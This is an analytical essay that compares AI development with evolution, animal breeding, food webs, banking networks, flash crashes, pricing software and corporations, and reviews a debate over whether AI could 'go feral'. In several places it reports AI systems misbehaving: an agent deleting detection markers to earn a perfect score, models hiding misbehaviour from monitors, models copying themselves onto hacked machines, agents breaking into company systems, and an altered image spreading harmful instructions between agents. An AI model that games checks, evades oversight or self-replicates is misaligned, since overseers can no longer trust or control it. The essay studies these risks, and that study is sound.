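*The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes Tierra, a digital world created by the ecologist Tom Ray in 1990, where programs evolved without a breeder. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory. Random mutations altered the copies, and when memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted some of them. Within hours, some descendants were only 45 instructions long. Some programs became parasites, which had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved to exploit the old ones.

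Parasites evolved in Tierra without Ray designing them. Short programs take less time to copy, so a program that lost its copying routine and used another's had an advantage. None of these programs was intelligent, which supports Müller and colleagues' claim that evolving AI could harm people long before it matched them in ability. Their biological example is rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. But Ray built his programs to copy themselves and put them in a world where success depended only on copying. Tierra therefore gives no evidence about whether AI systems will start to reproduce on their own, though it is good evidence about what follows once they do.

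The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The changes can improve the agents' skill at modifying code, including their own. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that Müller and colleagues see such techniques as edging closer to an ecosystem, and replies that people set the fitness test. The system picks which agents to modify mainly by their scores on SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. It is therefore a breeding programme, however much the agents rewrite themselves.

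He is right about who sets the test, but setting a test doesn't guarantee the behaviour it was meant to measure. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the machine in 2025, also asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their software tools. Although the researchers were in charge throughout, as a breeder is, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

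#### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also argue that control over AI is not centralised. Once developers publish a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it. Even if the developers selected for docility, platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attack.

Boudry answers that there are many kinds of dog because thousands of independent breeders had different aims. If people bred AI for attack, the resulting harm would come from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

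This answers the claim that such selection is blind, but it doesn't make the outcome safe. To prevent harm, a regulator has to deal with an addictive or hostile system whether or not anyone intended it. The distinction between breeding and blind selection matters more for predictions, because many breeders with different aims are less likely to push all AI towards the same selfish type.

#### Antibiotics

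Once AI systems reproduce on their own, attempts to remove them can make the problem worse, because imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for the systems that escape it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to antibiotic resistance.

For example, suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running and 100 of them are hard to detect. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and 12 or 13 resistant ones are left, so over 90% of the survivors are resistant. If they multiply again, each sweep will remove only about half of them.

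Boudry accepts this and finds it plausible that some AI will go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI could hunt down the feral kind.

The comparison with computer viruses is encouraging but limited, because most computer viruses copy themselves without variation and depend on a human author to improve them. Parasites that kill all their hosts tend to die out with them, so the surviving parasite species are a biased sample. Boudry himself mentions that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction, though he thinks feral AI would face much stronger opponents.

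### The letters of July 2026

Quillette published a version of Boudry's essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He condensed it into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which *PNAS* published with a reply in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. They want governments to act on the worst case because the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of human society.

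In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for the harm caution can do. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore agree about the most clearly dangerous step and differ mainly over AI that remains under human control.

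Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will increasingly have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that this was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes or embryos.

But a missed flaw can do far more harm in an AI model than in a dog. A breeder who misses a rare vicious streak in one dog puts a few people in danger, and can stop breeding from it after the first bite. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A thousand tests would miss this 99% of the time, but if the model handled 100 million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily.

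#### Does a deceptive model gain anything?

The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire other abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry argues that deception in the biological sense must benefit the deceiver. A moth understands nothing about the false eyes on its wings, but they help its genes spread. He argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit and only produces the kind of text that a deceptive person would write. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, likewise attributes apparent self-preservation in AI to imitation of the human behaviour in its training data.

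Imitation may well explain where the behaviour starts, but selection may still favour it afterwards. If a model passes its tests because it hides misbehaviour, developers are more likely to release it and to reuse the methods that produced it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour rather than stopping it. Boudry is right that developers also retrain models when they discover deception, but this selects against the deception they discover and may favour deception they miss.

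#### How close AI is to copying itself

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments on self-replication. In the 2025 experiment, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In the 2026 one, language models broke into computers through security flaws and copied themselves onto those machines without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

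Lo and Zhao mention a case outside such experiments, in which about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a 2026 OpenAI test helped break into the working systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader of Boudry's essay took the incident as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed.

It does show that AI agents can leave the place where people put them. But for natural selection to take over, copies would have to keep finding computers to run on, differ from each other in ways that later copies inherit, and reproduce for many generations without help. Nobody has reported this. Another reader's comment on the *Brooms* essay adds that AI can never be wild in the way wolves are, only feral. Feral dogs still behave more like dogs than like wolves because they descend from animals that people bred, and escaped AI would also start from what its developers trained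 into it.

### Does selecting for ability erode control?

Müller and colleagues' main objection to comparing AI with domestic animals is that people select the two for different traits. Farmers selected sheep for wool and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because people are cleverer.

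Boudry responds that chess computers now far surpass every grandmaster, after decades of programmers making them stronger, without having become any harder to control.

#### Tame foxes

The best-known test of how breeding changes behaviour began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms and bred only from the tamest. According to a 1999 account by Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment, the experimenters usually let no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females breed in each generation. Foxes in the tamest class sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked their keepers. They made up 18% of the pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

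Selection that people fully control can therefore change an animal's disposition within decades. Other traits also changed, although nobody had selected for them. Trut reported white patches in 12.4% of the tame foxes compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and tails curled into a ring in 9.4% compared with 0.8%. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that the evidence for these unselected changes is weaker than it looks, because the foxes descended from animals bred on Canadian fur farms since the late nineteenth century, some of which already had white patches.

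The fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that breeding can produce the opposite of aggression. But Belyaev selected for tameness itself, which he could measure by approaching a cage, whereas AI developers select heavily for ability, and a model may recognise when they are testing its behaviour. Side effects matter here because Müller and colleagues fear that selecting AI for other traits will lead to loss of control.

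#### The breeder's formula

Animal breeders can calculate side effects of this sort. If they select for trait *X*, the change in another trait *Y* in one generation is

*CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y*.

CR stands for correlated response. The intensity *i* is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average in *X*. The square of *h* is the trait's heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. The genetic correlation *r_G* runs from −1 to 1 and measures the correlation between the inherited influences on the two traits. The last term, *σ_Y*, is the standard deviation of *Y*.

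Let *X* be ability and *Y* controllability. An intensity of 1 means breeding from roughly the best 38%, and Belyaev's selection was considerably stronger, at about 1.7. If both values of *h* are 0.7 and *r_G* is −0.3, then

*CR = 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × σ_Y ≈ −0.15 σ_Y*.

Controllability falls by about 0.15 standard deviations a generation. If nothing else changes, after ten generations the average individual is less controllable than about 93% of the original population. If *r_G* is 0, controllability doesn't fall, however strongly the breeders select for ability.

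The argument about wool and chess is therefore about the value of *r_G*. Müller and colleagues think it is near zero for farm animals and negative for AI, while Boudry sees no reason why it should be negative.

Even a negative *r_G* doesn't make the loss inevitable, because breeders can select for both traits. In the standard two-trait version of the formula, selecting for controllability 0.3 times as strongly as for ability is enough to stop the decline in this example. Ability then rises by about 0.45 standard deviations a generation instead of 0.49, or 9% more slowly.

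Dairy farmers have faced a similar choice. Decades of selection for milk made American Holstein cows less fertile, and the decline stopped after breeders began to rate bulls on their daughters' fertility too. They could do this because failed pregnancies are easy to count. To do the same, AI developers would have to measure controllability about as reliably and accept slower progress when their rivals might not. Hendrycks's argument about competition is most convincing here, because it gives a reason why companies might refuse to slow down even slightly.

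#### What researchers would have to measure

Nobody knows the value of *r_G* for AI. To estimate it, researchers would need a measure of controllability, such as how often a model stops when told to or stays within limits that obstruct its task. They would also need records of which versions developers kept, how those compared with the versions they dropped, and how far differences between versions persisted in their successors.

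Comparing the models on the market won't show how ability and good behaviour are linked. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut less often than its predecessor in the small experiment described earlier, but its developers had been working on both ability and behaviour, so their work could explain the improvement. A better study would train many variants of one model for greater ability, without trying to improve their behaviour, and check whether the abler ones were harder to control. AI companies are best placed to do this because they have the discarded versions.

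In their *PNAS* letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators use an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, because officials can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until they can tell which of the two a system resembles.

"Controllability" also covers both whether an AI is inclined to resist people and whether it could succeed, which tend to be conflated in this dispute. Müller and colleagues emphasise the ability to resist, and selecting for general ability almost certainly increases it, because skill at hacking or persuasion is part of general ability. Chess computers are poor evidence about this, since chess skill isn't useful for escaping. Boudry emphasises inclination, and chess computers do give his view some support, since decades of selecting them for one kind of intelligence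 produced no wish to dominate. If both are right, AI will become increasingly able to resist control without becoming more inclined to, and safety will depend more and more on its inclinations staying as they are.

#### Where the formula fails

The formula works for populations in which many genes each have a small effect. It predicts only a few generations well because selection changes *r_G*. AI developers work with a few large models, borrow methods from unrelated ones and sometimes replace a whole design at once. A new training method could abruptly change the link between ability and controllability.

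The formula also predicts averages, but control over AI may depend on a threshold. A model can remain controllable through many gains in ability until one more gain lets it get past a safeguard, and the earlier trend would give little warning. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also make *Y* itself unmeasurable, which Belyaev's foxes could not do.

### A model of people and AI evolving together

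Selection could also favour AI that helps people, if people make helping worthwhile. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao modelled the conditions under which this would happen. Their model shows that depending on people isn't enough to make AI help them. The novelist Samuel Butler had suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them.

Lo and Zhao divide AI into lineages, such as families of models that share parameters and infrastructure. Each running copy either uses a share *c* of its resources to help people or uses all of them to replicate itself. A generation lasts between a few months and a year. In each generation, there is a probability *p* that a shock, such as a failure of the shared infrastructure, hits the whole lineage. After a shock, copies survive only if somebody restores them.

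In the simplest case, people restore only the copies that helped them, and AI can't restore itself. If a lineage's copies help people a fraction *f* of the time, its long-run growth rate is

*p log(f h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))*,

where *h_H* is how many copies people restore for each helpful one and *m* is normal growth. The rate is highest at *f = p/c*. With a 2% risk of a shock and a cost of 10%, selection favours helping 20% of the time. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest until the first shock and then disappear. Helping people works like insurance, and no copy has to care about people or understand the arrangement.

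The insurance loses its value if people make mistakes or AI can restore itself. Let *s* be how accurately people direct their help and *h_A* be AI's own capacity for restoration. The favoured share becomes

*f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)*,

or zero if this is negative. With the same *p* and *c*, reducing accuracy from 100% to 90% lowers the favoured share from 20% to about 8%, and below roughly 86% it is zero. With perfect accuracy, it reaches zero once AI's own capacity is about a fifth of people's. AI could therefore lose all incentive to help while it still depended on people for most of its repairs.

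People may also stop checking which AI deserves help, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits. If those who check gain nothing extra, selection in the model eliminates them. When AI can grow without people, some helpful behaviour may survive, but too little to stop the human population from declining. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the shocks, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52%.

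#### Penalties that are too strong

The model also covers the period in which people can punish AI by restricting how much it replicates. Suppose that helping reduces growth by 10%, faking good behaviour reduces it by 15%, escaping inspection reduces it by 20%, and inspectors misjudge 10% of cases. Honest compliance then wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's descendants. With a weaker penalty, selfish copies still outgrow honest ones, and with a stronger one, fakes do, because honest copies are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful fakes never are.

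This adds a mechanism missing from Müller and colleagues' argument, by which breeding itself can favour deception even when neither the people nor the AI intends it. It also suggests that better inspection may be more useful than harsher punishment, because honest compliance wins out across a wider range of penalties when there are fewer inspection errors.

#### What the model assumes

The results are theorems, but they hold only under Lo and Zhao's assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI activity harms human population growth, and don't derive this from an account of the economy. They also assume that copies in a lineage act independently. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, and if a whole lineage acts as one, mixing helpful and selfish behaviour no longer spreads the risk. Selection then generally favours either purely helpful or purely selfish behaviour.

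Most of the results assume that AI immediately adopts the behaviour that selection favours. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human control ends, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, assuming 50 AI generations per human generation. People could change the rules many times in that period. Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate the risk of shocks, the accuracy of human judgment or AI's capacity to restore itself.

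The model's most important assumption for the dispute with Boudry is that differences in replication determine how AI behaves. Developers can override those differences by retraining an AI, as in the example of the flatterers. The model also assumes that people become better or worse at rewarding helpful AI only as one inherited type outbreeds another. Real governments and companies could change whom they reward within a year by passing a law or rewriting a contract.

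## Ecosystems and markets as evidence about many interacting AI systems

A population of AI systems could cause harm without evolving, because systems that work well alone may fail when they interact. For example, in 2011 two Amazon sellers of the same biology textbook each let a simple program set the price. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charged 1.2706 times the rival's price. Either rule is harmless if the rival's price stays fixed, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.27 every round, until it reached about $24 million.

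*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what could go wrong among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The paper objects that developers test these agents in isolation, although the agents will increasingly interact with each other. Ecologists and economists have studied failures caused by such interactions for decades, so part of the evidence comes from food webs and financial markets.

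### May's stability criterion

In 1972 Robert May showed that an ecosystem becomes less stable as it gains species and links between them, if the links are random. Many ecologists in the 1960s had believed that more species and links made an ecosystem more stable.

May's model starts with *S* species in equilibrium, so that every population stays constant. Each species would return to equilibrium by itself after a small disturbance. May then links the species at random. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, which ecologists call connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, so effects are as likely to be harmful as helpful. If *xᵢ* is how far species *i* is from its equilibrium, then

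*dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ*,

where *aᵢⱼ* is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. The first term pulls the species back, with a strength of 1, and the sum contains the pushes from all the others.

Roughly *SC* other species push on each one. Because the pushes have random signs, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number, to *σ√(SC)*. This is a rough version of the argument, and May's own derivation relied on the theory of large random matrices. He found that a large community is almost certainly stable if

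*σ√(SC) < 1*

and almost certainly unstable if *σ√(SC)* is greater than 1.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.3. With 100 species, *σ√(SC)* is 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, so the community is stable. With 150 species, it is 0.3 × √15 ≈ 1.16, so the community is unstable. The community becomes unstable at about 111 species, even though no individual species or link has become more dangerous.

Instability here means that small disturbances grow. The populations may then crash, settle into a different equilibrium or cycle, and the criterion doesn't show which. May also noticed that dividing a community into blocks helps stabilize it. In one set of computer runs, communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the communities were stable.

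### Why real food webs can be large

Ecologists' main reply was that real food webs aren't random. When foxes eat hares, the foxes gain and the hares lose, so the two effects have opposite signs. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how much this matters. Their result for such paired effects amounts to

*σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects within a pair. In May's random community, *ρ* is 0. If every link joins a predator to its prey and the strengths follow a bell curve, *ρ* is about −0.64, and the limit in the example rises from 111 species to about 840. If the two species in each pair either help each other or harm each other, *ρ* is about +0.64, and the limit falls to about 41.

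Allesina and Tang also proved that predator–prey communities are less likely to be stable when they have the structure of a realistic food web. Jacquet and colleagues (2016) examined 116 real food webs and found no relation between their stability and the number of species, the connectance or the strength of interactions.

May's theorem is therefore correct but does not predict which real ecosystems are stable. Applying it to AI agents requires knowing how the agents respond to each other, because the number of agents and links alone is a poor guide to stability.

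### From food webs to banks

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied these ideas to banks. Their paper *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) argues that regulators had tried to make each bank safe but neglected the system the banks formed.

They describe a simple model in which banks lend to each other. Suppose each bank has assets of 100, with 30 lent to other banks and 70 in outside assets such as mortgages. Each also has capital of 4, the amount it can lose before it fails. One bank loses 40% of its outside assets, or 28. Its capital absorbs 4, and the banks that lent it money lose the other 24. With four lenders, each loses 6 and fails too, but with eight, each loses 3 and survives.

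More links make the banks safer in this example, the reverse of what May found for random ecosystems. Haldane and May acknowledge this, and add that when failures do spread through a densely linked system, they involve more banks. They thought other ways for shocks to spread were more important. A failing bank sells assets in a hurry, which lowers their price and hurts every bank that holds them. Frightened banks also stop lending, which leads others to stop too, and neither of these shocks weakens as it spreads.

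Haldane and May also worried that banks had become too alike. Suppose there are five banks and five independent kinds of asset, each with a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and all five fail together with a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. If every bank holds an equal share of everything, their formula gives

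*5⁵ × 0.01⁵ / 5! ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹*.

Each bank is now millions of times safer, but the whole system is 26 times as likely to collapse, because the banks can only fail together.

Haldane and May recommended larger reserves for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, more variety among banks, and barriers to stop failures from spreading. These ideas came after the crisis, so they can't be credited with predicting it. Haldane and May also acknowledged two major differences between ecosystems and banks. Today's ecosystems have survived a very long process of selection, while modern finance is recent. And finance has often seen "survival of the fattest", because governments rescue large banks.

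#### What critics said and what later work found

In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Johnson compared the model to a paper plane, which can teach people how planes fly but shouldn't be enlarged and boarded. He objected mainly that a tiny change in such a model's assumptions can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Standard food-web models also keep their members and links fixed, while banks and the links between them can change within moments. He wanted researchers to test the model rigorously against financial data before anyone based policy on it. Froude could scale up the results from his ship models because he knew which law each force followed, but nobody had comparable laws for banks.

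The economist Thomas Lux, writing in the same *Nature* forum, was more sympathetic. He thought systems with similar patterns of connection might behave similarly, though he didn't think banks were like predators and prey. Economists had focused so heavily on individual banks and investors that they had little to say about the system as a whole.

Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2015 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed that, in their model, dense links protect banks against small shocks but spread large ones. The same year, Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young concluded that losses on loans between banks seldom spread far unless something amplifies them, such as falling asset prices. This agrees with Haldane and May's view of which routes matter most. In 2017 Marco Bardoscia and colleagues found that adding links can make a financial network unstable by creating closed loops,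 around which distress grows. They also found that this doesn't depend on the details of how banks interact, which answers part of Johnson's objection.

The general warning from ecology therefore applied to banking too, since a system of individually sound banks can be fragile. May's specific rule about links carried over only after researchers had built models of banks.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

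Automated traders are a closer comparison for AI agents than banks are. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published that September.

Share prices had already fallen that day because of fears about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell, each minute, a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the fund had taken more than five hours.

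High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers. They soon resold the contracts, often passing the same ones rapidly back and forth among themselves. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders passed another 10,000 among themselves in that same minute, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared.

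Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the contracts fell about 3%, and soon afterwards it fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many automated traders had withdrawn because their programs stop when prices move abnormally. With so few traders left, some orders went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

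Automation accounted for the speed of the fall, the feedback between volume and selling, and the way so many buyers withdrew within moments. It had nothing to do with investors' nervousness or the fund's wish to sell, and markets crashed long before there were computers.

How much the fund's order contributed is disputed. The exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. According to the slides of *The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of a price movement for the first five seconds and against it after ten on the three days before the crash. They traded much the same way on 6 May. Their ordinary behaviour made the crash worse once somebody else was selling heavily, but they did not cause it.

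This is good evidence that programs can fail together while each does what its owner intended, but weak evidence about how often they do, since researchers study that afternoon because it was so unusual. The damage was also brief, and a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the contracts' price.

### How Hammond and colleagues use this evidence

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. In markets, where people want competition, agents may collude instead.

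*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the 2010 stock market flash crash as its main example of a feedback loop. It predicts more such loops as fast AI agents take over work from people, because competition rewards speed and leaves human supervisors less time to react. The report also cites mathematical work in which learning agents behave chaotically more often as their number grows. It describes no known cases of such chaos in leading AI systems as of early 2025, and most of the work it cites used simple programs in small, abstract games.

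Their own experiment shows a milder failure. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the result. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost an average of about 6% of the remaining accuracy, which an editor might accept in a single rewrite. Newer models probably lose less, but errors would still add up over a long enough chain.

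Deliberate attacks can also spread between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one altered image made an agent follow harmful instructions and pass them on in ordinary exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. Epidemics grow in the same way at first. If each infected agent infects one new agent per round, the number infected doubles each round, so 20 rounds are enough to reach a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

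### Petrol prices in Germany

The best measurements of automated systems interacting in a real market come from German petrol stations, which began to use self-adjusting pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues quote early estimates from a 2020 working paper. The published study is by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), and Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on it, summarise the figures. Both sources are in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

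No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed prices, how fast it responded to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017.

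Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways. A busy station, for example, might have earned higher margins anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from its brand's general tendency to adopt, and used that prediction to estimate the software's effect. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

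That pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each also became more likely to match a rival's price cuts immediately, but not its price rises. Cutting prices is pointless if rivals match the cut immediately, so prices stay high without any agreement.

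The study is limited because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, and they don't know whether competing stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov stress that there is no direct evidence of illegal conduct. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes a related dispute about laboratory simulations, where high prices may arise only because the programs have not explored enough alternatives.

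Drivers were still harmed, and no station's software could have caused that harm alone. But the harm differs from the instability that May's criterion describes, because the high prices were stable and appeared in markets of two or three stations. Economic theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows, whereas a random ecosystem becomes less stable as the number of species grows. Adding agents could therefore reduce the risk of collusion while increasing the risk of instability.

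### Populations of language-model agents

Petrol-pricing software is much simpler than a language model. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested language models directly with a naming game, which researchers had long used to study how people come to share conventions. In each round, two agents each pick a name from a list, and they score if the names match. Agents remember only their own recent rounds and never see the whole group.

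The groups nevertheless came to share a name. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) stresses that they also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents began with no preference. A bias of this kind can build up from small differences in how agents respond to success and failure, which a test of one agent's first choice would not detect. For example, if the odds in favour of one name rise by 10% each round, even odds become 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 to 1 after 30 rounds.

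Once a group of AI agents had settled on a name, a small minority that always used a different one could convert everyone else. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found similar tipping points in groups of people. This is the clearest case in this section of researchers testing a prediction from a social system on AI agents, and the prediction held.

Critics suspected that the models were repeating what they had read about the game, and thought it trivial that an agent sticks with a name that has just worked. The researchers replied that an agent's next partner is usually new, so sticking with a name that worked locally can hinder general agreement. The first objection matters less if the question is what AI agents will do, because a shared bias has the same effects whether it comes from the game or from the training data.

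Groups don't always reach complete agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group was using three or fewer names within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups settled on a single name in the early phase of the experiment. Whether many agents end up sharing one habit or several may therefore depend on who meets whom.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that simulations with language models are still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently. This is a serious problem for researchers who use the agents as substitutes for people, but a smaller one for those studying AI agents, since the inconsistency is part of what they want to understand. A larger problem for them is that agreeing on a name to earn a few points is very different from doing paid work with tools, money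 and conflicting instructions.

### Many copies of one model

Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of models to run most AI agents. Copies of one model may misread the same situation in the same way at the same time. Ecosystems and markets are more varied, since no ecosystem consists of copies of one animal and even similar banks have different managers.

May's criterion shows why this could matter. It assumes that agents' effects on one another have random signs and partly cancel. Suppose instead that agents amplify each other, as when each sells because others are selling, with an average effect of strength *μ*. The effects on each agent then add up to about *SCμ*. With 100 agents, *C* = 0.1 and *μ* = 0.3, the total is 3, compared with 0.95 for random effects of the same typical size. Instability begins at about 34 agents instead of 111. Similarity among copies is dangerous when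 their shared response amplifies disturbances, but it can steady the market if they all tend to buy when others sell.

Haldane and May's identical banks were at least safer individually, because each held a mixture of assets. Copies of a model that check each other's work lack this benefit, because they have no such mixture. If ten independent checkers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, all ten miss it once in 10 billion cases. If they are copies that always miss the same cases, all ten miss it 10% of the time. Real copies would fall between these extremes, since their instructions and random choices differ.

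Similarity can help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that faces a copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as a way to avoid conflict. The same reasoning could lead similar pricing agents to keep petrol prices high, or lead a model to overlook the misbehaviour of a copy it is supposed to monitor.

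The experiments so far can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) tested four different models, but each group contained only copies of one model. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the same task to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with some groups made up of copies and others of different models, and vary how many others each agent interacts with. They could also pause a group, change one agent and run it again from the same point, which nobody can do with a food web or a stock market.

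## Companies and states as evidence about powerful agents

A company is also a system of many interacting parts, but people usually treat it as a single agent. They say that Microsoft wants higher profits, and can predict much of what it does on that basis. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies really are agents, and considers them a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He counts anything as an agent if it has something like beliefs, something like goals, and the ability to act on both. Firms and states meet this definition, but the pedestrians on a street, as a group, don't.

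Companies and states can do things that no individual can, such as build a space rocket or fight a war. They may therefore be evidence of what happens when people create agents more powerful than themselves.

### How a group can do what no member wants

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first court heard inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the accused to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial. But if the judges vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two votes to one, and the court refuses the retrial.

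The same kind of procedure can produce a decision that nobody supports. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and each doubts a different condition. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the company launches a product that all three think it shouldn't launch.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes what such cases show. It reports an empirical test that found no break between a group's attitudes and its members', and treats the puzzle as a lesson about designing institutions. The comparison with AI doesn't depend on which view is right, because a company's conduct can depart from what its people want in more ordinary ways. A manager who hates pollution may still pollute if the shareholders would otherwise replace them with someone who will.

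### Two opposite lessons

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers was an early proponent of the comparison. Kuipers (2012) saw very little risk of robots taking over, but argued that people already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations, and need ways to make them behave responsibly.

In *Accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*, a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra draws a more worrying lesson. She points out that a corporation consists of people but often pursues something other than an average of what those people want. If people can't keep an organisation made of people aligned with their wishes, they may find it even harder with a machine. Cotra doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. She calls analogies "leaky" and thinks the field needs experiments that can distinguish between possible futures.

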